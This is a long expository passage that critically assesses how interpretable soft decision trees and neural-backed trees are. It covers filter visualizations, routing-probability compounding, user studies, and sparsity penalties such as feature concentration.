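Frosst and Hinton write that one can understand why a soft tree gave an image a certain class by simply examining all the filters on the path from the root to the leaf. The explanation is a list of these filters, each marked "left" or "right".

A filter for images has one weight per pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture the size of the input. Light areas show where ink pushes the image towards the right branch, and dark areas show where ink pushes it left. A single tree also covers every input, which Frosst and Hinton count as an advantage over existing ways of explaining networks. Searching for an input that strongly activates a hidden unit finds only one of many inputs with the same effect. Fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, as Marco Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed, requires a new model for each region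 of interest.

### Two readings from 2017

Frosst and Hinton illustrate the idea with a four-level tree for MNIST digits, with 15 filters and 16 leaves. They label each branch with the digits that are still likely. Only 3 and 8 remain at the rightmost filter in the bottom row of filters, which responds to ink in two areas that would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8.

Their other example is the root of the Connect4 tree. They read its filter as separating games with pieces placed at the edges of the board from games with pieces placed in the centre. They suggest that separating these games first helped the tree because the two kinds progress so differently.

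Both interpretations are the researchers' own. They report no test of whether other people would interpret the filters the same way or could use them to predict what the tree will do. Later work has repeated the claim anyway. For example, *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (2023) cites the 2017 paper when it calls soft trees more interpretable than neural networks, and it also suggests examining the weights at the splits for insight.

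The filter for 3 and 8 is probably among the easiest to read, because only two classes remain at that node. It is also the only one of the 15 that Frosst and Hinton describe in words. The root filter has to divide all ten digits, and a filter that sends, say, 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8 one way may not match any recognizable shape. The interpretation also depends on the node's position, because ink in those two areas has the same effect on the filter whatever the digit is. The filter therefore identifies an 8 only among images already known to be a 3 or an 8. The pictured four-level tree, whose accuracy the paper doesn't report, is also much smaller than the eight-level tree that scored 96.76%.

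In the Connect4 example, the picture shows which squares affect the first split, but not why the tree learned to use them. The balance penalty is strongest at the root, so it favors a filter that divides the positions into equal halves, even if the halves aren't distinct kinds of game. Training several trees from different random starting weights would show whether the same division recurs. The tree also predicts the wrong outcome for about one position in five, so conclusions about the game should be drawn from it cautiously.

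Pictures like these need spatial data, and Frosst and Hinton say they focused on such data for visualization. On Letter, where each input is 16 measurements, a nine-level path has only 144 weights. But these weights don't form a picture, so a reader has to go through them as numbers.

### How much there is to read

How much a person must examine to follow a soft tree's decision depends on the tree's depth and on how it makes its prediction. For MNIST, each filter has 784 weights.

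| Tree and prediction | Filters involved | Weights involved |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels, most probable leaf | 4 | 3,136 |
| Four levels, all-leaf average | 15 | 11,760 |
| Eight levels, most probable leaf | 8 | 6,272 |
| Eight levels, all-leaf average | 255 | 199,920 |

Nobody could check 6,272 numbers by hand, but viewing them as pictures is easier because neighbouring pixels often form areas that the eye takes in together. Eight pictures are a reasonable number to look at, but 255 are too many.

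A picture of a filter still leaves out the node's bias and inverse temperature, which also affect the decision. Suppose the filter for 3 and 8 gives a typical 8 a weighted sum of 3.0 and a typical 3 a weighted sum of 0.4. With a bias of −1.5 and an inverse temperature of 1, the node sends the 8 right with probability 0.82 and the 3 with probability 0.25. If the bias is 0 instead, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.60, so the node sends both digits mostly to the right, even though the picture is the same. To know what a node does with an image, the reader needs both values and has to judge how much ink falls on the filter's light and dark areas.

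Weighted sums are awkward even with four features. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compares the roots of two trees that learned CartPole. The hard tree tests whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.800. The soft tree computes

σ(−1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99)

where the inputs are the position and velocity of the cart, then the angle and angular velocity of the pole. When all four are zero, the cart is standing still in the middle with the pole upright, and the root sends 73% of this input one way. It is hard to say what question that answers.

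The size of a weight isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. Cart position and pole angle have similar weights here, 1.14 and 0.94, but different ranges. In the simulator's usual units, an attempt ends when the cart is 2.4 from the centre or the pole has tilted by 0.21. If the tree receives its inputs in those units, the position can shift the sum by up to 2.7 in either direction and the angle by only 0.2.

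This comparison is the judgement of researchers who were proposing a method for training hard trees. But they had to reduce the soft tree from size 7 to size 4 before they could draw it. If size means depth, the tree went from 127 nodes to 15. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* points out that the paths through a soft tree are explicit even when a single node depends on many inputs.

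Long paths are a separate problem. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied how well people understand several kinds of explanation for image classifiers, including a tree for recognizing bird species that had 511 nodes and made up to ten decisions per image. The tree overwhelmed participants in pilot studies, so in the main study people judged only the last two decisions. It compares parts of photographs instead of applying filters to pixels, so the result is little evidence about filters, but it does suggest that paths of eight or ten decisions are hard for a reader to follow.

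### How much of the input follows the path?

The path to one leaf fully explains a soft tree's decision only if nearly all of the input's probability goes to that leaf. Small uncertainties at each split compound along the path, as they do in the 15-level forests.

| Routing probability at every node on the path | Leaf's share after four levels | Leaf's share after eight levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41% | 17% |
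| 0.90 | 66% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% |

Even if each of the eight nodes on a path sends 90% of an input along it, the leaf at the end receives only 43%. Under the all-leaf average, the other leaves then carry 57% of the weight. For the leaf to receive half of the input, each node must send about 92% along the path. Frosst and Hinton don't report how firmly their trees routed inputs.

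It may also be unclear which path to follow. As the first section noted, taking the likelier branch at every node, which is the natural way to read a tree, doesn't always lead to the most probable leaf. Suppose that the root of a two-level tree sends an input left with probability 0.6. The left child splits its share evenly between two leaves, while the right child sends 95% of its share to one leaf. That leaf has probability 0.38, but a reader who takes the likelier branch at the root goes left and reaches a leaf with probability 0.3.

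| Leaf | Path probability |
|---|---|
| left, left | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 |
| left, right | 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 |
| right, left | 0.4 × 0.95 = **0.38** |
| right, right | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

A reader who takes the likelier branch goes left at the root and ends at a leaf with probability 0.30, but the most probable leaf, with 0.38, is on the right. The reader can't explain why that leaf is the most probable from the filters on its path alone, because the ranking also depends on the even split at the left child, which isn't on the path.

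Firm routing removes this problem. The route to any other leaf leaves the path at some node, so that leaf can't receive more than the probability sent off the path there. If every node on an eight-level path sends at least 82% of its probability along the path, the leaf at the end gets at least 20%, and no other leaf can get more than 18%. The reader can then identify the most probable leaf from the eight filters alone. With softer routing, the reader may have to look at other parts of the tree.

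### Does using only one leaf solve the problem?

The objection about the missing 57% applies only when the prediction averages all the leaves. Frosst and Hinton use the most probable leaf's prediction, so the other leaves don't affect the answer, even if together they receive most of the probability. The prediction is therefore based on the single path to that leaf, and is only slightly less accurate than the average.

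I think this reply is good but limited. The filters on the path are as dense as before, and the choice of leaf still depends on a comparison between leaves that can be close. In the two-level example, suppose a small change to the image raises the root's probability of going left from 0.60 to 0.66. The leaves on the left now get 0.33 each, and the one on the right gets 0.32. The prediction moves to a leaf on the left, which may give a different class, and the new path shares only the root with the old one. The all-leaf average would change only slightly.

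So two nearly identical images can receive quite different explanations, each correct for its own image. Showing the path probabilities of the chosen leaf and the next most probable leaf would warn the reader about such cases, though it would not make the filters easier to read.

### What have user studies tested?

Several researchers have tested people on trees that began as soft trees or were trained by similar methods. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people an online questionnaire about policies for the pole-balancing task. The policies were a tree, a decision list (a chain of tests, each of which either gives the answer or leads to the next test) and a simplified neural network. Each person worked out what each model would do in five situations, then rated statements such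 as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale.

Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, tested models that learn from human examples which task to schedule next. Twenty university students predicted the choices of a tree and a network. There were only three tasks to choose from, and the researchers rounded the numbers in both models to the nearest 0.25 to keep the survey short.

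Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, asked 34 people to calculate the outputs of driving policies. Each person saw a tree, the same rules written as a paragraph, and a network. For each model, participants worked out the acceleration and the lane change for three inputs, giving six answers.

The results all favoured the trees over the networks.

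| Study | Participants | Ratings for the tree | Time with the tree | Correct answers with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues, pole balancing | 15 | higher | shorter | not reported |
| Paleja and colleagues, scheduling | 20 | higher | shorter | more |
| Paleja and colleagues, driving | 34 | higher | shorter | more |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant, but the studies are small and some details weaken their evidence. In a further comparison from the scheduling study, people got more answers right with the tree than with a network that scores one task at a time, but they were not significantly faster (p = 0.37). That study's supplement also reports 35 responses in total but lists groups of 14, 11 and 15, which add up to 40.

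In the driving study, accuracy, time and ratings did not differ significantly between the tree and the paragraph. This suggests that the advantage came from the short set of explicit conditions, and that drawing them as a tree added little. People also did not improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, which Paleja and colleagues attribute to fatigue or to easier questions at the start.

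### Did the participants see soft trees?

All three studies showed people hard trees instead of soft ones. Silva and colleagues hardened their tree first, so that each node compared one feature with a threshold and each leaf gave one action. The scheduling study also used trees hardened after training. In the driving study, the trees already used one feature per test and all-or-nothing routing during training, and their leaves held simple formulas for the outputs.

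Silva and colleagues name the weighted sum at each node and the gradual transition of the sigmoid as the two obstacles to an interpretable tree. Paleja and colleagues write that soft trees "are not interpretable", and they group them with neural networks as black-box methods in their table of driving results. Paleja and colleagues didn't test this judgement on people, but neither group regarded its own studies as evidence for soft trees.

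The pole-balancing study may even count against soft trees. Its participants used a simplified network. Silva and colleagues had removed the activation functions and reduced the weights to on-or-off values to make the calculation less frustrating. Without activation functions, a network only adds up weighted inputs, which is also what a soft node does before it applies the sigmoid. People still took longer with this network than with the hard tree and gave it lower ratings. With a soft tree, they would have to do a similar calculation at every node on the path, with unrounded weights. When they saw the full network afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up if they'd had to use it.

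This evidence is indirect, because none of the three studies used pictures of filters, which people may be able to judge without calculating anything. In more recent work, researchers still choose models with simple rules. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people predict the moves of a tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers chose that tree because it had the clearest if–then rules.

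Simple rules aren't easy for everyone, either. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 participants predicted an agent's decisions better from a tree than from a text description, but those with little computer science experience did better with the text. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), several people had difficulty interpreting or explaining a tree with only two features and two layers. Many of them looked mainly at the branch that applied to their own case. That fits with explaining a prediction by its path, but such readers would probably miss another path with nearly the same probability.

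Researchers could test the 2017 claim directly by showing people an image and the eight filters on its path, then asking which way each filter sends the image. Even someone who judges each filter correctly 90% of the time would get all eight right only 43% of the time, assuming independent mistakes.

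## Can a tree be read when a deep network makes its splits?

The filters in Frosst and Hinton's tree act directly on pixels, so a reader can at least look at them. In a neural decision forest, each split depends on a number that a deep network computes from the image. The reader can still see the path an image takes, such as left at the root and right at the next node. But explaining the choice at each node means explaining an output of a deep network, which is the problem the tree was meant to avoid.

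The ImageNet model that Kontschieder and colleagues built in 2015 has nearly a million splits across its thirty trees, if a depth of 15 means 15 levels of splits. Even with perfectly hard routing, one image passes through 15 splits in every tree, or 450 in total. A reader who spent one minute on each split would need seven and a half hours to explain one prediction.

Researchers have tried to find out which pixels affect a split, grow trees whose branches specialize, and build the tree from the classes.

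### Which pixels move a split?

Li and Cheng (2019), in *Visualizing the Decision-making Process in Deep Neural Decision Forest*, computed the gradient of a split's routing probability with respect to every pixel. Plotted as an image, this gradient is a saliency map, which is bright where a small change to the input would change the routing most. Their single tree of depth 9, trained on features from a convolutional network, reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and up to 93.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For some randomly chosen test images, they drew a map for each split on the most probable path.

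The object in the picture usually affected the routing more than the background did. In some examples the bright areas moved considerably from one split to the next, which Li and Cheng take as a sign that different splits depend on different regions. The routing was also close to all-or-nothing, so these paths accounted for most of the probability.

The gradient of a linear split on raw pixels is the filter multiplied by a number, so it has the same pattern for every image and one picture is enough to show it. With a deep network, the pattern changes from image to image, so each gradient map shows only how one split responds to one image.

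A gradient can also miss the evidence that decides the routing. Suppose a split responds to the amount of blue in an image, b, but only up to a limit:

f = 4 × min(1, b) − 2

An image with b = 3 goes left with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The map is blank because b is already past the limit, so slightly more or less blue doesn't change the probability. But removing all the blue would cut it to 0.12.

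Even an accurate map shows where the important pixels are but not which visual feature the split depends on. If the map highlights a ship's hull, the split may depend on the hull's shape, its colour or the edge between hull and water. Li and Cheng didn't test whether people could use the maps to predict how the tree would route a new image.

### Growing the network and the tree together

In a neural decision forest, one network computes the features for all the splits. *Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2018) instead distributes the network over the tree. Layers on the edges transform the data on its way down, a small network at each node routes it, and each leaf has a linear classifier. Images that take different paths therefore pass through different layers.

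The tree starts with one transformation and one classifier. The algorithm then visits the leaves level by level and tries two changes at each:

- **Split:** add a routing network and two new leaves.
- **Deepen:** add another transformation to the edge above the leaf, with a new classifier after it.

The method trains only the new parts and freezes the rest of the tree. It keeps the better change if its validation loss is lower than that of any earlier version of the tree, and otherwise leaves the leaf alone. When no leaf can be improved, gradient descent trains the whole tree together.

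The table shows the most accurate single trees that Tanno and colleagues trained from scratch, and versions that lack one of the two ingredients.

| Model | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive neural tree, all leaves | 0.64% | 8.31% |
| Adaptive neural tree, one path | 0.69% | 8.32% |
| Without routing | 0.74% | 9.29% |
| Without transformations on the edges | 3.18% | 39.29% |
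| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.82% | 8.71% |

The ordinary networks are LeNet-5 and All-CNN, and the strongest network in the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison had an error of 3.74%. Following only the likelier branch at every node barely reduces accuracy, so a single path accounts for nearly all of the prediction. But most of the accuracy comes from layers that people can't read, since removing the transformations on CIFAR-10 adds 31 points of error, compared with one point for removing the routing.

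As evidence that the branches specialize, Tanno and colleagues plotted which classes reach each node. In one CIFAR-10 tree, the branches separated natural from man-made objects, and road vehicles from other vehicles. The training loss did not specify these groups. However, they describe this example as particularly easy to interpret and warn that the best hierarchy for a task need not match human intuition.

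They also took predictions from the leaf that each image was least likely to reach. The error rose from 0.69% to 86.18% on MNIST and from 8.32% to 74.28% on CIFAR-10. In two trees with smaller modules it rose above 97%, which is worse than guessing randomly among ten classes. A leaf that specializes in trucks would get most animals wrong, but a leaf that receives few images could do just as badly. In one tree, a leaf received only 0.09% of the validation images after the final training phase, so it was probably the least likely leaf for many of them.

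Both results show which images go where in the tree, but not what a routing network detects. In the larger CIFAR-10 tree, each routing network has two convolutional layers of 128 filters. If its input also has 128 channels, the network has about 295,000 weights and biases, compared with 785 for a node in Frosst and Hinton's MNIST tree.

### Building the tree from a network's last layer

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, keep a trained network and replace only its last layer with a tree. That layer normally has one weight vector for each class, and the class's score is the weighted sum of the network's features. The construction of a neural-backed decision tree uses these vectors:

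1. Scale the class vectors to the same length.
2. Merge the most similar vectors or groups of vectors, two at a time, until one tree contains all the classes. Each leaf is a single class.
3. Give every inner node the average of the vectors of the classes beneath it.

To route an image, a node computes a score for each child from the child's vector and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Each class has exactly one leaf, so the probability of a class is the path probability of its leaf, and using the most probable leaf always gives the same prediction as averaging over all leaves.

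Averaging the vectors has the same effect as averaging the scores, so the tree can work from the network's class scores alone. A tree with four classes might, for example, first separate animals from vehicles.

| Class | Network's score | Average score of its group | Probability of its group | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 | **0.437** |
| Frog | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.001 |
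| Ship | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.350 |
| Truck | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.212 |

The low score for frog pulls down the animal average, so the root slightly favours vehicles. A hard tree would then predict "ship", but the soft tree predicts "cat" because its strong preference for cat over frog outweighs its slight preference for vehicles. Wan and colleagues count this ability to recover from early mistakes as an advantage. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, their best tree scored 67.72% with soft routing and 64.39% with hard routing. But the reader then gets an explanation that favours vehicles at the root even though the final prediction is a cat.

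The example also shows how little of the network the tree explains. Every routing probability follows from the class scores, and the deep layers that produce those scores are as opaque as before. The tree can show that a prediction was a close call between two groups of classes, but not which features made it close.

Ordinary training separates the classes but not the averages of groups of classes. Wan and colleagues therefore retrain the network with a second loss, the cross entropy between the labels and the path probabilities. The weight of this second loss starts at zero because the class vectors mean little early in training, then grows as the weight of the ordinary loss shrinks. With a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-100, the tree scored 61.93% without this loss and 77.09% with it.

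They report that the trees match or beat the original networks. The retrained network can also run with its ordinary last layer, which gives a fairer comparison with the trees.

| Data set and network | Original network | Retrained network, ordinary last layer | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% |
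| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% |

On CIFAR-100, nearly all of the gain comes from the retraining. On TinyImageNet, the tree is 2.3 and 0.8 points less accurate than the same retrained network without the tree. These losses are small, and on ImageNet the tree scored 76.60%, against 77.23% for the original network. A neural decision forest that Wan and colleagues trained with ResNet18 scored much lower on CIFAR-100, at 67.18%, though they trained it for comparison and may have tuned it less.

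### What the surveys measured

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys comparing the tree's explanations with saliency maps for an ordinary network. In the first, people saw explanations for three images and had to pick the image the model had misclassified. The tree's explanation was a list of decisions such as "Animal (90%)" and "Mammal (95%)", with the final decision left out. Out of 600 responses for each method, 237 were right with the tree and 87 with the saliency maps.

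If every response picked one of the three images, guessing would give about 200 right answers, so the tree's explanations were only about six percentage points better than guessing. Wan and colleagues describe them as nearly three times better than saliency maps, but most of that difference comes from how badly people did with the saliency maps. People did only slightly better than guessing with the tree partly because about 37% of its errors happen at the last decision, which the survey hid. If people guessed on those, they were right about 43% of the time on the other errors.

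The second survey used images so blurred that people classified only 27.2% of them correctly without help. Their accuracy rose to 42.5% after they saw two conflicting predictions, one from the tree and one from the ordinary network, each with its explanation. People agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%, although each model was right on exactly 30% of the images. The tree's accuracy therefore did not justify the extra agreement, yet Wan and colleagues present it as an improvement in trust.

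In the third survey, both models gave the same answer, and people chose which explanation they trusted more. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree. When the shared answer was wrong, 73.5% preferred it. Because the preference was stronger for wrong answers, it isn't evidence that the explanation helps people check the model. Kim and colleagues reported a similar problem with other kinds of visual explanation. Their participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

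### Does a node test what its name says?

The words "animal" and "mammal" in these explanations come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. Each node gets the name of the closest concept that covers all the classes beneath it, so a node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". The name depends only on those classes, not on what the node responds to. Many of the nodes seem to group classes by visual properties, such as being cylindrical, or by setting, such as water. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that WordNet has no suitable names for these properties and settings.

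An appendix to *NBDT* describes how to check a node's name by counting how many images of classes the network never saw in training, such as elephants, go down the branch the name predicts. For the "animal or vehicle" node of the WideResNet tree, 80–95% did. With a weaker ResNet18 tree and images from TinyImageNet, the figure was 75% for "animal or vehicle" and 55% for "placental or vertebrate". A node with two branches can get about half right by chance, so "placental or vertebrate" explains almost nothing. Its two categories also overlap, since placental mammals are vertebrates. The second branch probably holds classes such as bird and frog, whose closest common ancestor is "vertebrate".

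Even a high score doesn't confirm that a node tests what its name says. Suppose a node responds only to the setting, and 90% of the test photographs show animals and vehicles in their usual settings. The node would then score 90% as an "animal or vehicle" test without responding to either. Checking whether a node responds to the object or the setting requires images in which the two don't match. In the appendix's experiment with a CIFAR-10 tree, 88% of seashore photographs went to the branch for vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly ending at "ship", although they contained no vehicle. Of the teddy bear photographs, 90% went to the animal branch, where "dog" was the most common class.

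Another approach trains the nodes to match the groups. *DecisioNet* (Gottlieb and Werman, 2022) clusters classes that an existing network tends to confuse, then trains each routing network to send every class to its assigned side. On CIFAR-10, the first split is again between animals and vehicles. The node's name now describes what it was trained to output, but the node may still use the background to choose a branch. And because every leaf can predict any class, an image can take the vehicle branch and still be classified as a cat.

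Adaptive neural trees, neural-backed trees and DecisioNet all make this division between animals and vehicles using different methods, so it is probably a real regularity in how networks treat the ten classes. But shape, texture and setting all help to separate the two groups, and the agreement doesn't show which of them a given split uses. The same limit applies to *Hierarchical Retrieval at Scale* (2025), which measures how well the nodes at each level of a learned tree match ImageNet's classes. The agreement rises to about 0.8 out of 1 at the deepest level. Some of that rise is built into the measure, because a level with only two nodes can't distinguish 1,000 classes, however clean the split is.

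Accuracy doesn't always show whether the groups are meaningful either. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) built the same kind of tree on three hierarchies, which came from final-layer weights (as in neural-backed trees), image features, and random groupings of the classes.

| Data set | Final-layer weights | Image features | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.00% | 92.26% | 90.82% |
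| CIFAR-100 | 71.13% | 72.16% | 69.97% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 66.24% | 65.79% | 60.44% |
| TinyImageNet | 70.84% | 71.24% | 60.35% |

On CIFAR-10, random groups did almost as well as groups from the final layer. They did about six points worse on the bird species and about ten points worse on TinyImageNet, which have 200 classes each.

A more direct remedy is to include something readable in each test. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), each node checks for a learned image patch that the reader can see. The comparison still uses a network's features, though, and Kim and colleagues found that what prototype-based models treat as similar often differs from what people see as similar. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues' study hid the similarity scores these models use and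 asked people for overly fine ratings.

Wang and Paschke use phrases instead of patches. CLIP, a pre-trained network that matches images with text, scores how well an image fits phrases such as "pointed ears", and each node routes on a weighted sum of these scores. With 60 suitable phrases, the tree reached 91.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 60 unrelated phrases from a dictionary, it still reached 76.46%, so a node can route well on phrases that have nothing to do with the image. Suitable phrases can also mislead. In one example, the tree classified a belted kingfisher partly on the phrase "orange streaks", although the bird in the photograph had none.

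## Can training make a soft tree simpler while it stays soft?

An eight-level soft tree for MNIST has 255 nodes even if fewer would be enough, and every node assigns a weight to each of the 784 pixels. Training can simplify the tree while keeping the sigmoid routing by concentrating each split on a few features, adding nodes only where the tree still performs poorly, or having many nodes share a small set of features. Each method reduces the number of features, nodes or parameters, but that helps a reader only if the number reflects what makes the tree hard to follow.

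### Fewer features in each split

Counting the nonzero weights in a split is a poor way to measure how many features it uses, because gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero. The effective number of features uses each weight's share of the total instead, ignoring signs:

ρⱼ = |wⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖ|

effective number = 1 / Σⱼ ρⱼ²

Weights of 3, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The squared shares add up to 0.44, so the effective number is 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. Three equal weights would give 3, and a single nonzero weight would give 1.

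In *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, Qiqi Yang adds a penalty that pushes this number down during training. For a node with d features, the concentration is

C = (Σⱼ ρⱼ² − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

A node's concentration is 0 when all its weights are equal in size and 1 when one feature has all the weight. For the weights 3, 1 and 1, it is 0.16. The penalty is a strength, set before training, multiplied by one minus the average concentration over all nodes.

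The more common L1 and L2 penalties penalize the size of the weights, L1 by their absolute values and L2 by their squares. Halving every weight in a split only makes its routing softer, and the split still uses the same mix of features. This lowers both the L1 and L2 penalties but leaves the concentration penalty unchanged.

The penalties also change the weights 3, 1 and 1 differently. L2 shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, for instance to 2.7, 0.9 and 0.9, which leaves the effective number at 2.3. L1 subtracts the same amount from each weight. If that amount is 0.5, the weights become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective number falls to 1.8. The concentration penalty raises any weight whose share is above the sum of the squared shares, here 0.44, and lowers the others. It therefore raises the 3 and lowers both 1s, unless the classification loss has a stronger opposite effect.

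Yang, Wen and Li (2019), in *DeepHoyer*, had already used the effective number, under the name Hoyer-Square, as a penalty for pruning neural networks. They kept fewer than 2% of the weights in a small network that classified digits with 98.4% accuracy. They deleted the small weights after training and then retrained the rest, whereas Qiqi Yang leaves the small weights in the tree.

Qiqi Yang tested the penalties on two small data sets. Wine has 178 samples with 13 chemical measurements each, and Digits has 1,797 8-by-8-pixel images. The trees had 7 and 63 nodes. The figures are averages over five runs.

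| Penalty | Wine: effective features | Wine: accuracy | Digits: effective features | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 100.0% | 45.28 | 92.3% |
| L1 | 5.23 | 100.0% | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| L2 | 8.49 | 100.0% | 43.25 | 96.0% |
| Concentration | 1.54 | 93.9% | 9.06 | 94.6% |

The concentration penalty reduced the effective number of features by about 80% on both data sets. On Wine, accuracy fell by 6.1 points, or about two extra errors per run on 36 test samples. On Digits, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but L1 and L2 raised it more. L2 helped most and barely changed the effective number of features, so the gain on Digits probably came from regularization in general, not from using fewer pixels.

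The table doesn't show that L1 can't achieve the same concentration. Qiqi Yang used the same L1 strength on both data sets but made the concentration penalty 50 times stronger on Wine than on Digits. A stronger L1 penalty might have left fewer features. The paper also doesn't report significance tests or how much the results varied between runs.

On Digits, nodes differ widely in how many pixels they depend on. The mean concentration was 0.66, and if every node had that value, each would have an effective number of 1.5. The actual average effective number was 9.06, so some nodes must still depend on many pixels.

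Many small weights can also matter together even when the effective number is low. Suppose one of 64 pixels has a weight of 3 and the other 63 have weights of 0.03. The effective number is 2.6, but with pixel values between −1 and 1, as in this experiment, the small weights can shift the sum by up to 1.89, more than half as much as the large one. A reader who ignores them will sometimes predict the wrong branch. Qiqi Yang leaves it to future work to check how faithfully single-feature rules would reproduce the nodes.

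The penalty also worked in reinforcement learning. The effective number of features fell from 2.94 to 1.62 out of four on CartPole, and from 9.46 to 1.96 out of 14 in a small version of Pac-Man. The trees still succeeded in every evaluation episode. These figures come from one of only two runs on each task, so Qiqi Yang calls the evidence preliminary.

The paper defines interpretability as having visible paths and nodes dominated by a few features, so the penalty improves it almost automatically. Qiqi Yang suggests a human study as later validation but says the structural measurements don't require one.

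Some separate evidence suggests that using fewer features helps people predict a model's output. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Each participant saw a model with either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for every apartment in the experiment. Participants guessed the model's output best when they saw two features and their weights.

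A node in a soft tree also computes a weighted sum, so this result supports concentrating its weights on a few features. However, a concentrated node still gives some weight to the other features, which the two-feature model ignored entirely. Being able to guess the model's output also didn't make people better at using it. In the first experiment, participants who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, because the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out what was unusual about the apartment.

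For images, concentrating a split's weights on a few pixels may make the split harder to understand. Frosst and Hinton could interpret their filter for telling 3s from 8s because its weights covered whole areas of the image. A test on one pixel is easier to state, but it's less clear how that pixel relates to whether the digit is a 3.

The effective number also covers only one split at a time. If seven nodes each use a different feature, every node scores 1, but the reader has to keep track of seven features. *Sparsity in Optimal Randomized Classification Trees* (Blanquero, Carrizosa and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by adding two penalties to soft oblique trees trained on labels. An L1 penalty reduces the number of features in each split. The other penalizes each feature's largest weight anywhere in the tree, so reusing a feature at another node adds to this penalty only if its weight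 there is larger.

Blanquero and colleagues also tested their trees on Wine, with three splits and a steep sigmoid that made the routing nearly hard. With no penalty, the average split left 15% of the features unused, and accuracy was 96.6%. At one setting of the L1 penalty, the unused share rose to 64%, leaving about five features per split, and accuracy was 98.2%. At the strongest setting, about one feature per split remained, and accuracy fell to 76.4%. They call sparsity "a proxy for interpretability" and didn't test their trees with readers.

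### Nodes only where they help

A full tree uses as many nodes for easy inputs as for hard ones. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) instead fixes the number of nodes and lets some branches grow deeper than others. The teacher is a network that controls a heat pump in a simulated building by choosing among five power levels. Its inputs are the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. Its reward falls as discomfort and the cost of electricity rise.

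The student tree grows as follows:

1. Train one soft node and its two leaves to match the teacher on all the recorded situations.
2. Divide the situations between the two leaves according to the node's routing.
3. Find the leaf whose distribution over actions is furthest from the teacher's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal.
4. Replace that leaf with a new node and two leaves, and train them only on the situations that reach it.
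5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tree has its full number of nodes.

İrsoy and colleagues also grew soft trees by replacing leaves, but they kept a new node only if it lowered the validation error. Here the next node is placed according to the distance from the teacher. If the teacher nearly always switches the pump off on warm afternoons, one leaf can cover them all, leaving the spare nodes for cold mornings.

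This method loses part of the benefit of soft routing. Each node is soft while it learns, but the method divides the data with hard splits and keeps earlier nodes fixed. A poor split at the root therefore remains, as in an ordinary greedy tree. Van Puyvelde and colleagues also harden the finished tree and keep one feature per node, so the tree that runs the heat pump is no longer soft.

The paper compared asymmetric and full trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes, trained on two months of data and tested on 14 other days. With enough nodes, the asymmetric trees earned average daily rewards closer to the teacher's than full trees of the same size did. The paper presents the rewards only as box plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

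Part of the gain may come from how the trees were trained rather than from their shape. The full trees learned all their nodes at once, while the asymmetric trees learned one node at a time. Van Puyvelde and colleagues say that training all nodes together was sometimes unstable because a change near the root alters what every lower node receives. Growing a full tree one node at a time would show how much of the gain came from stability and how much from placing the nodes better.

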